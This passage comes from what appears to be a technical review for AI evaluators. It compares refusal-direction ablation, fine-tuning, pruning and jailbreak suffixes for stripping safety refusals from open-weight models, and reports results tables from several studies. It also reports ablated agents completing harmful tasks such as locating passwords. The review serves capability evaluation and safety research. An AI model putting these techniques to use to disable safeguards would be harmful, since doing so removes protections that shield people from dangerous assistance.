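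The equivalence fails in some newer designs. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 normalise a block's output and multiply each entry by its own learned factor before adding the result to the stream. If the factors were 2 and 1, the edited output (4, −3) would become (8, −3). Its dot product with r would be 3×8 + 4×(−3) = 12, so the output would again contain some of the deleted direction. An evaluator can correct the weight edit for these factors, or edit the activations instead.

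### Tests on 13 chat models

A difference between two averages shows only that r is correlated with refusal. To test whether r causes refusals, Arditi and colleagues tried removing and adding it in 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Removing r reduced refusals and led to answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

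These experiments are good evidence that r has a causal role, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. If so, ablating r might also change the model's behavior in other ways, for instance by making it leave out a safety warning that belongs in a correct answer.

The edit's success also depended on the system prompt, at least in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on 159 harmful requests from another set, HarmBench. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The prompt's wording can't fully explain the drop, because the same prompt lowered the edited Qwen 7B's rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Llama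 2 may follow system prompts more closely. An evaluator with the weights can leave the prompt out, but should report having done so.

A model can answer a harmful request without refusing and still give a harmless answer. One edited model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round. Another, asked for a bomb recipe, gave one based on baking soda and citric acid. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored refusal and harmfulness separately.

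Arditi and colleagues used refusal ablation to edit a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. Unlike fine-tuning on compliant answers, the method required no examples of harmful answers.

### Collateral damage

Arditi and colleagues also gave the original and edited models six general tests. On five, including MMLU and GSM8K, most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The worst exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K. All 13 edited models did worse on the sixth test, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Their scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of this loss could be an unavoidable result of removing refusals, because the questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, where a model's caution may help it answer correctly.

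Later work suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained a direction instead of computing it from averages. They adjusted r to minimise

L(r) = *a*·L(ablate) + *b*·L(add) + *c*·L(retain),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that set the balance. The first term falls when a model without r answers harmful requests, and the second when adding r makes the model refuse harmless ones. The third penalises any change that removing r makes to ordinary answers. Across seven models, the difference-of-averages direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 5.6 points on average, and the trained direction by 3.1. The two were about equally good at removing refusals, so nearly half of the original loss seems to come from a poor estimate of the direction. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that most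 of the candidate directions from averages in the Qwen 2.5 models had unacceptably large side effects.

An average can be a poor estimate because r contains every consistent difference between the two sets of requests. Harmful requests from a safety test differ from everyday ones in topic and tone as well as in harmfulness, so deleting r also deletes some information about topic and tone. Young's literature review cites a 2026 preprint by Petrov in which matching the topics of the two sets, which seems like the obvious remedy, produced no working refusal direction.

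Another problem is that the edit sets the component along r to zero, even though it is normally nonzero for harmless requests. In the two-dimensional example, the harmless average (2, 0) has a dot product of 6 with r. Ablation moves it to (1.28, −0.96), away from where the model's activations for harmless requests usually lie. One could instead set the component to its usual value for harmless requests. Young reports that Marshall and colleagues built this correction into their 2024 account of refusal. A different fix removes the part of r that lies along the harmless average before ablating. In the example, r becomes (0, 4) and the edit leaves (2, 0) unchanged.

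The edit also shrinks the weights, which changes the scale of everything computed from them. Some versions restore each row's original size afterwards. Even so, general benchmarks may miss some side effects. Young cites work by Fafuła in which models made more optimistic decisions after refusal ablation, on a task they had never refused. A capability test that involves judging risks could show a similar shift.

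### One direction or several

For an evaluator, it is enough that removing a single direction stops a model's refusals. The model doesn't also have to represent refusal along a single direction, though the two claims tend to get mixed up in this dispute.

Wollschläger and colleagues have strong evidence that refusal is not controlled by a single direction. In all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with no negative weights. Removing a direction sampled from a cone could suppress refusals, and adding it could cause them, although more of the sampled directions worked badly as the number of dimensions grew. Ablation would still need to remove only one direction if removing any one of them disables refusal.

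Whether the directions belong to separate mechanisms is harder to establish. Wollschläger and colleagues found that even when two directions were at right angles, removing one could still weaken the other in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions that affected refusals passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference-of-averages direction. However, all the directions were trained towards the same target answers, which came from models that already had the difference-of-averages direction removed, so the search may have missed mechanisms that this removal doesn't affect.

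In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at refusals for reasons other than safety. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions in Gemma 2 9B had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect in all three models tested, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The directions mainly changed the style of the refusal, with one producing moral objections and another short statements of confusion.

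Joad and colleagues report that deleting the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the other kinds of request. On a pool of harmful requests, deleting the same direction turned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals into answers, depending on the model, while deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of request turned 69.5% to 87.1%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the claim about safety refusals, and may partly result from estimating the directions from 32 requests of each type. The high figures suggest that the different refusals share a large common component, which a varied set of requests captures better. Removing every kind of refusal may be a mistake for a capability test, because the model may also lose honest admissions of ignorance, as happened with Ko and colleagues' data filter.

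Two other recent studies, both described in Young's review, also suggest that refusal has something closer to a single control. Wang and colleagues (2026) could steer safety refusals along one dimension. Pan and colleagues (2025) found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B, along with smaller ones, such as one for role-play, that adjusted its effect.

The best evidence against the second claim comes from larger models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations and found the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. It then removed up to five of these directions, the main one completely and the others partly. The table shows how often each model agreed to a harmful request and gave harmful information.

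| Model | Unedited | One direction, from averages | One direction, Winninger's method | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction was enough to stop the refusal of most requests in the smallest Qwen 3 model but had almost no effect in the two largest. Removing random directions had no effect on the 8B and 14B models, so the gain from removing extra directions in the 8B model wasn't just due to general damage. However, the extra directions didn't behave like refusal directions as Arditi and colleagues define them. When Winninger added the second one to the 8B model, it caused some refusals and then gibberish. Adding the third or fourth had no clear effect,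 and adding the fifth had none.

These results come from a short workshop paper about one model family. A language model judged the answers, and Winninger warns that changing its instructions can change the scores. His success rate counts only answers that contain harmful information, so a useless answer is a failure even if the model didn't refuse. His harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic. That setup failed in Petrov's preprint, although Winninger's data worked well enough on the small models. Ablating even five directions left the 14B model's refusal mostly intact. The model may store refusal in a way that no small set of directions captures, or Winninger may have looked for the directions in the wrong layers, since he describes his way of choosing layers as very basic.

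Later layers may also compensate for what an edit removes. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They searched for sets of features whose removal made the model comply. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features they identified were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. When they removed only the active features, the number of harmful requests Llama complied with fell from about 600 of 861 to 372. In Gemma, it fell from about 280 to 103. Their explanation is that removing some active features causes the inactive ones to switch on and restore the refusal.

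Arditi and colleagues' edit gives some protection against this compensation because it removes r at every layer, which prevents later layers from writing it again. A later layer could still produce a refusal along some other direction. But compensation isn't inevitable, since removing one direction weakened another in Wollschläger and colleagues' experiment.

Developers could also train a model to withstand ablation. Young's review cites a defence that cut the success rate of refusal-direction removal from 53% to 10% in Llama 3 8B. Another defence lets the removal succeed but makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information. An evaluator who only counted refusals would mistake such a model for a good helpful-only model and underestimate the deployed model's knowledge.

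One direction accounts for most refusals in many models, but an evaluator can't assume that it will in the next one. In Young's tests, newer releases refused more often after ablation than older ones in some model families but not in others. Measuring the remaining refusals is more informative than determining how many directions there are.

### Jailbreak prompting

A jailbreak does not change the deployed model's weights, so the model's knowledge and skills stay the same. If a jailbreak produces a correct and detailed answer, the deployed model can produce that answer, unless the prompt supplied the important parts. The same answer from a modified model is weaker evidence of what the deployed model can do, because the modification might have added the skill.

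Some jailbreaks are templates that people write to wrap around any request, often by giving the model a role to play. Others use an automated search to find extra text that makes the model more likely to comply. The search can be run once to find text that works on many requests, or separately for each one.

At least one automated jailbreak works much like a temporary ablation. Arditi and colleagues studied a suffix, a string of text added to the end of a request, that got Qwen 1.8B to comply. They compared the model's activations on 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with this suffix and with a random one of the same length. The effective suffix reduced the component along the refusal direction r to about the level of harmless requests, while the random one left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to r shifted their attention from the request to the effective suffix.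 Wollschläger and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect with suffixes that weakened one of their independent refusal directions and got the model to comply 36% of the time.

Other jailbreaks may act differently. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* cites findings by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that some jailbreaks lower refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

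*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) proposes searching for safety features that a jailbreak has switched off, which a search limited to active features would miss. An evaluator who uses two different jailbreaks to get past refusals may therefore be testing the model in two different internal states.

The altered input can also make the task harder. A model that has to keep up a role or work around a string of nonsense may have less capacity left for the question and answer it less accurately, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. The shift of attention in Qwen 1.8B shows one way this could happen, though Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix in one small model and did not measure whether its answers got worse.

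### Why jailbreaks don't add up to a model

Success varies with the method, the model and the request. Arditi and colleagues compared their edit with several jailbreaks on the 159 HarmBench requests, using each model's default system prompt. The figures are the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

| Model | No attack | Human-written templates | One suffix for many requests | A suffix for each request | Refusal ablation |
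|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 20.0% | 34.5% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 36.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 73.3% | 79.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 31.5% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% |

Searching for a separate suffix for each request worked best on Llama 2, but it still failed on about two thirds of the requests. The search also uses the model's weights, so someone with only chat access to a closed model would have to find suffixes on an open model and try them on the closed one. Arditi and colleagues describe the evidence that suffixes transfer as unclear. These models and attacks are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

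A partial success rate again leaves some answers missing. Trying more prompts helps only with requests that have some chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance, ten attempts will get at least one answer 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time.

More attempts can also inflate the score. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, an evaluator who collects ten answers and keeps the best will find a correct one 97% of the time. A fair comparison has to give the other model ten attempts as well. When Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether sampling several refusal directions beat using one, they generated the same number of answers with the single direction.

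Long tasks are harder still, because the jailbreak has to work at every step. If a task has 20 steps and the model has a 95% chance of continuing at each one, it will reach the end only 36% of the time, even if it has all the necessary skills. The evaluator can rewrite the prompt after each refusal, but they are then contributing to the work and may give away part of the solution.

An ablated model may also refuse some requests, but it is a fixed set of weights that an evaluator can run on any test and share with another team. Someone who relies on jailbreaks can share only the prompts and the answers they got. If the developer updates the model, the team has to recheck every prompt.

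## Side-by-side experiments on open-weight models

Separate studies are a poor basis for ranking the routes, because researchers use different models, requests and judges. A few experiments avoid this problem by applying more than one route to the same model. Most of them compare fine-tuning with refusal ablation.

### An early test on Llama 3 8B

Arditi and colleagues ran a small comparison of three modified versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct in their 2024 paper on refusal ablation. In one they ablated the refusal direction r. In another they subtracted r from the activations at a single layer, which shifts every activation by the same amount, including those that already contained little of r. They fine-tuned the third on 243 harmful requests with compliant answers. Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model that rarely refuses, wrote five answers to each request, and the researchers kept one that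 contained no refusal phrase and that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss on web text | Loss on Alpaca answers | Loss on the original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Direction ablated | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Direction subtracted | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
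| Fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

The refusal score is the share of answers to harmful requests that contain a stock phrase such as an apology. The safety score is the share that the classifier labelled safe, so a low score means the model usually produced harmful content. Fine-tuning removed refusals slightly more thoroughly than ablation on both measures. The classifier labelled 92% of answers unsafe after fine-tuning and 85% after ablation.

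The other columns give the cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a model predicts an existing text. Supervised fine-tuning minimises this loss, averaged over the tokens of the text. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability per token. For the unmodified model's own earlier answers to harmless instructions, this probability was 82% under the unmodified model, 81% after ablation, 76% after fine-tuning and 64% after subtraction. Ablation therefore changed the model's ordinary behaviour least. Subtraction also did worse than ablation on this measure in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, probably because it pushes the activations for harmless requests away from their usual values.

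On Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers, the fine-tuned model's loss fell well below the original's. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the Mistral answers in its training data resemble those in Alpaca, and that the model picked up their style. A change in loss shows that a model writes differently, but not whether it has gained or lost knowledge. The texts were also all ordinary, so the losses don't measure how well either method preserves skill on dangerous tasks.

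### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They applied the software described in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* to 11 chat models. Six came from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five from Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

They fine-tuned copies of each model on three separate datasets. One contained 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other two contained 50 and 1,000 examples from a public safety dataset, all with safe answers. They used these two to check whether a well-meaning customer could remove refusals by accident. They also ablated every model they could, then ran three tests on all the versions.

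- For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so even a model about to refuse received a score.
- For compliance, they wrote 1,111 open questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks with the help of another language model. An automated grader called StrongREJECT judged whether each response complied.
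- For answer quality, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the responses to 100 harmless trivia questions.

The table gives the results for biology and for quality. "Fine-tuned" refers to the 51 harmful examples.

| Model | Compliance, original | Compliance, ablated | Compliance, fine-tuned | Quality, original | Quality, ablated | Quality, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 67% | 58% | 80 | 81 | 58 |
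| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 85% | 70% | 89 | 87 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 98% | 73% | 93 | 92 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 100% | 81% | 96 | 95 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 99% | 78% | 97 | 98 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | – | 80% | 97 | – | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | – | 51% | 69 | – | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75% | 92% | 79% | 87 | 82 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 99% | 98% | 93 | 93 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20% | 100% | 95% | 95 | 94 | 88 |
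| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21% | 98% | 92% | 97 | 97 | 89 |

Dombrowski and colleagues summarise the Llama results as showing that the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests and the modified ones with up to 95%. However, the original versions of both 70-billion-parameter Llama models and all the Qwen models complied with 5% or more. The 95% figure is also slightly too low, since ablation raised compliance to 99% or 100% in several models.

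Ablation produced more compliance than fine-tuning on the harmful set in all nine models that received both treatments, and in all three subjects. It also reduced quality less. Eight of the nine ablated models scored within 2 points of the original, while fine-tuning lowered scores by 5 to 23 points. The paper's text puts the typical loss for fine-tuned Llama models at 10 to 30 points, which is more than its detailed results support.

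Ablation changed accuracy on the WMDP knowledge test by at most 2 points in any subject. Fine-tuning on the harmful set also changed it by at most 2 points, except in the smallest Qwen model, which lost 6 points in biology and 5 in chemistry. The largest losses came from fine-tuning on the 1,000 safe examples, which lowered the cybersecurity scores of the two biggest Qwen models by 8 and 9 points.

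Those safe examples also raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on biology from 0% to 86%, compared with 73% for the harmful set, even though many of the safe answers were refusals. This may be partly because the harmful set was poor. Two of the three sample answers printed in the paper agree to help but only ask the user for more details, and the third gives a rough outline before asking for more details too. A model that learned to imitate such answers might agree to help but say little of substance, which could lower both its compliance score and its quality rating.

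### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a model would give a correct and usable answer to a dangerous request. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be risky. They therefore use

effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate,

and define the safety gap as the difference between this value after and before the safeguards are removed. For Llama 3.1 8B on biology, the original model scores 0.73 × 0.00 = 0. The ablated version scores 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73 and the fine-tuned version 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. The safety gap is thus 0.73 by one route and 0.53 by the other, although the two modified models know about the same amount. The difference comes almost entirely from compliance.

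The product equals the share of correct answers only if a model is equally knowledgeable about the requests it accepts and those it refuses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and complies with 60. The product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. But the model will answer 50 correctly if it accepts every question it knows the answer to, and only 10 if it knows the answers to all 40 that it refuses. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. This uncertainty nearly vanishes when compliance is close to 100%, as it is for most of the larger ablated models.

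Even then, the estimate can be too high for two other reasons. First, WMDP consists of harmless questions about subjects related to weapons, so a model may do well on it and still be unable to answer a dangerous request, a source of overestimation that Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Second, guessing raises the score. On cybersecurity, the unmodified Qwen 2.5 0.5B scores 0.25 (0.34 accuracy × 0.73 compliance), but a model that guessed among the four options and complied as often would still score 0.18 (0.25 × 0.73).

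The test also reads only a single letter, so models that normally reason before answering get no chance to do so and may score too low. Scores may be too high for models whose long answers have deteriorated, since they can still pick the right letter. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lost 23 points in answer quality but no accuracy on biology, and the product doesn't reflect the drop in quality.

The size of the safety gap also depends on how often the original model refused. With ablation, the gap for biology is 0.36 at 1 billion parameters, 0.73 at 8 billion and only 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B, because the unmodified 70B model already complied with 39% of requests. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow, which holds here between the smallest and largest Llama models but not between the 8B and 70B models. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should look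 at its score after the refusals are removed rather than at the gap.

### How far ablation's lead holds

The toolkit's results favor ablation, but they compare it with only one kind of fine-tuning on very little data. Dombrowski and colleagues tried nothing like the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss, which left almost no refusals and preserved the model's test scores. Their quality test is also undemanding. According to FAR.AI's summary, the rating is independent of truthfulness, so a fluent but wrong answer to a trivia question could score highly.

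The table has no ablation results for Llama 3.1 405B or the smallest Qwen model. The toolkit could not modify a model as large as the Llama on the available hardware, so the team fine-tuned a compressed version with separate software and did not manage to ablate it well. Fine-tuning on the harmful set lowered that model's quality by only 5 points, one of the smallest losses, so ablation had little room to do better. In the smallest Qwen model, no direction reduced refusals without disturbing harmless answers. All 11 models date from 2024, and Young found that some newer models are harder to ablate.

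*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared the routes on harder tasks and included reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The fine-tuning method was jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful training requests contain jailbreak text. Of the 5,000 training examples, 2% were harmful and the rest were text completions based on a collection of books. Halloran measured refusals on 323 harmful requests and general skills on seven standard benchmarks.

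| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, fine-tuned | Refusals, ablated | Skill lost, fine-tuned | Skill lost, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
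| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Ablation and fine-tuning each removed more refusals than the other on three of the six models. Ablation preserved skills much better, with an average relative loss of 2.2%, compared with 13.4% for fine-tuning. The worst damage was to instruction following. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.9 on IFEval before modification, 30.9 after fine-tuning and 80.3 after ablation. Fine-tuning also made the models less faithful to source texts. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised long dialogues, 54.7% of its summaries contained factual inconsistencies before modification, 96.7% after fine-tuning and 43.3% after ablation.

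Much of this damage may come from the training mix. Earlier researchers had shown that mixing a small share of harmful examples with harmless ones could get past the moderation of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. An evaluator who holds the weights doesn't need to evade moderation and has no reason to train an assistant mostly on book text. Halloran's results are good evidence against using this recipe for capability tests, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning on high-quality answers or with reinforcement learning.

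The results for reasoning models also weaken the case for ablation. Ablation reduced the skills of the three ordinary models by an average of 0.3% and those of the three reasoning models by 4.0%. Qwen3 4B Thinking had the worst result, since it lost more skill to ablation than to fine-tuning and still refused 70.6% of the harmful requests. Halloran used Arditi and colleagues' code with few changes, which meant locating the refusal direction just before the model starts to write. In a reasoning model, whether it refuses may not be determined until later, while it is thinking, though Halloran did not test this.

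Halloran then had each model write jailbreaks against two other models. Each attacker had 200 harmful goals, with up to 20 attempts at each, and could revise its prompt after a failure. This tests whether the modified models are capable as well as willing. The ablated version succeeded more often than the fine-tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B succeeded on 64.6% of goals before modification, 70.4% after ablation and 35.2% after fine-tuning. An evaluator who tested only the fine-tuned copy would have reported a success rate little more than half that of the original. Running the unmodified model on the same tasks exposes this kind of failure, because the original's score is a lower bound on its capability.

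On 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, ablation scored highest in all six models, but often by a negligible margin, such as 98.0% versus 97.8% for Qwen3 4B Instruct. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B already gave helpful answers to 98.1% of these requests, so the test left almost no room for improvement.

Halloran also trained the ablated models on ordinary instruction data as a possible defence. Their success at writing jailbreaks fell by an average of 37.5%, without a large loss of general skill. An evaluator who tries to repair an ablated model with further training could therefore weaken the ability being tested, and might not detect the loss with general benchmarks.

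Ablation may not be the least damaging way to edit weights either. *TwinBreak* (2025) compares it with pruning, which removes selected parts of the network, on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Pruning raised the average success rate on harmful requests from 5.7% to 74.4%, and ablation raised it to 57.8%. The ablation average includes zeros for two Gemma models in which the method found no usable direction. Pruning lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, by 1.2%, and ablation lowered them by 4.2%. Halloran found losses of at most 0.2 points on the same test in ordinary chat models, so the result of ablation may depend heavily on the model and the implementation.

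*TwinBreak* also describes a way to limit the damage further by having the pruned model write only the opening of an answer and the original model write the rest. This suits a capability test because the deployed model's own weights produce most of the answer. The original model could still start refusing partway through, especially on a long task.

### Ablated models as agents

The comparisons so far mostly involve single answers. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) tested ablation on agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B a simulated mailbox, cryptocurrency wallet and file system, along with real web search. The agents received 28 harmful tasks, such as finding someone's password in a set of files, and 24 harmless ones.

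| Model | Harmful tasks completed, of 28 | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18 | 7 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ablated | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ablated | 26 | 0 | 19 |

Refusal depended on the setting. When Lermen and colleagues gave the unmodified models the same 28 harmful requests in an ordinary chat, both refused all of them. A refusal rate measured in chat would have badly overstated how often the 70B model refused as an agent.

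Ablation generalised well from chat to tool use, since the researchers computed the direction from ordinary requests and it still removed every recorded refusal. However, the 70B agent completed eight more harmful tasks after ablation, and it had refused only seven before, so at least one gain came from a task that the original model had attempted and failed. The extra success could be due to chance, or the original model could have refused partway through, since the researchers checked only the final output for refusals. Some tasks also relied on the agent's own report of success, and ablation might have made the model more optimistic and so too ready to claim it.

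The 8B results are harder to interpret. That agent also gained eight tasks, although only three refusals were recorded. Yet according to a caption in the same paper, the original refused most of the harmful tasks.

The two models together completed 43 of 48 harmless tasks (90%) before ablation and 38 (79%) after it. Lermen and colleagues call the drop small and not significant, but with only 24 tasks per model, the experiment could not have detected moderate damage. Long tasks may be more sensitive to small losses in capability than multiple-choice tests, because an error at one step can spoil the rest.

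The experiment didn't include a fine-tuned version, so it can't show whether ablation or fine-tuning makes the better agent. Every run also used a system prompt stating that no rules applied to the model, so the results describe ablation combined with permissive instructions. Most of the tasks involved persuasion, searching or reading files, which are far easier than the tasks that worry evaluators most.

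### Comparisons with prompting and base models

Few experiments compare prompting with changing the weights, and those that do mainly measure how often each method succeeds. Arditi and colleagues' tests on HarmBench included PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one language model writes and revises prompts for another, using only chat access to the target. With PAIR, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 51.5% and 58.0% of requests, compared with 78.0% to 84.3% with ablation. On the two larger Llama 2 models, PAIR succeeded more often than ablation, with rates of 15.0% compared with 6.9% on one and 7.5% compared with 4.4% on the other. Those runs used the default system prompt, which makes ablation much less effective on Llama 2.

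Which route works best can also change when a developer defends a model against one of them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines models whose safeguards are meant to survive harmful fine-tuning. These safeguards could still be bypassed by ablation and by prefilling, which supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Neither method involves training, so a defence that only makes training harder leaves the model's existing knowledge accessible. The paper also proposes a defence that includes ablation in safety training, and reports that it made both ablation and fine-tuning less successful. An evaluator who gets a low score from one route on a defended model should therefore try another before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

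These comparisons almost never include earlier checkpoints. *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including base models, chat models and models with added defences. It measures refusals and performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But it is designed to test how well models resist tampering, so it attacks base models like any other model and doesn't examine how well they predict the abilities of the finished assistants.

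Arditi and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions, but only by their activations. In four pairs, they took the refusal direction from the chat model and looked for it in the base model. In both models, harmful requests produced a strong component along that direction and harmless requests a weak one. Safety training therefore seems to use a distinction that the model learned in pretraining. This comparison doesn't measure how much skill the base model lacks. Ko and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B remains the closest thing to a direct test. They found that a model trained from the base without refusals outperformed a fine-tuned copy of the aligned model, but they didn't test ablation or jailbreaks.

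## Tests of refusal ablation across many models

Refusal ablation did well in most of the side-by-side experiments, but those covered only a few model families, and most of the models came out in 2024. Philipp Weidmann, who develops the open-source ablation tool Heretic, has since reported that older models usually lose their refusals easily, but that removing a direction often fails on the latest ones. Young tested this claim in his 2026 preprint.

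### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young tested an older and a newer release from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small), with 22 to 32 billion parameters, plus a pair of smaller Qwen models. He used Heretic to apply four editing methods to every model.

- Plain ablation removes the difference-of-averages direction.
- Projected ablation first takes out the part of that direction that lies along the harmless average, and restores the size of each row of weights after the edit.
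- Four-direction ablation groups the harmful requests by their activations and removes a separate direction for each of four groups.
- Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), Weidmann's own method, doesn't look for directions. It learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, in the same form as the low-rank adapters used for fine-tuning.

ARA chooses the correction that minimises

L = *a*‖G′ − G‖² + *b*[d(H′, G) − *c*·d(H′, H)].

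G and H are the matrix's outputs for harmless and harmful requests before the correction, and G′ and H′ are its outputs afterwards. The function d measures the distance between two sets of outputs, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. The first term keeps the harmless outputs close to their old values. The bracketed part falls as the harmful outputs move towards the harmless ones and away from their old values. In principle, the correction can disable a refusal mechanism of any shape, but it may overfit the few hundred requests it learns from.

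For each method, Heretic searched through 100 settings. Young discarded those that changed the model's ordinary behaviour by more than a fixed limit, and kept the one that left the fewest refusals on 100 practice prompts. He then gave the edited models 972 other harmful prompts. Public test sets supplied 772 of these, and he put together the other 200, which asked for malicious code. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, classified one answer to each prompt. The table gives the share it labelled as refusals.

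| Model | Unedited | Plain | Projected | Four directions | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 67.8% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 41.7% | 10.8% |
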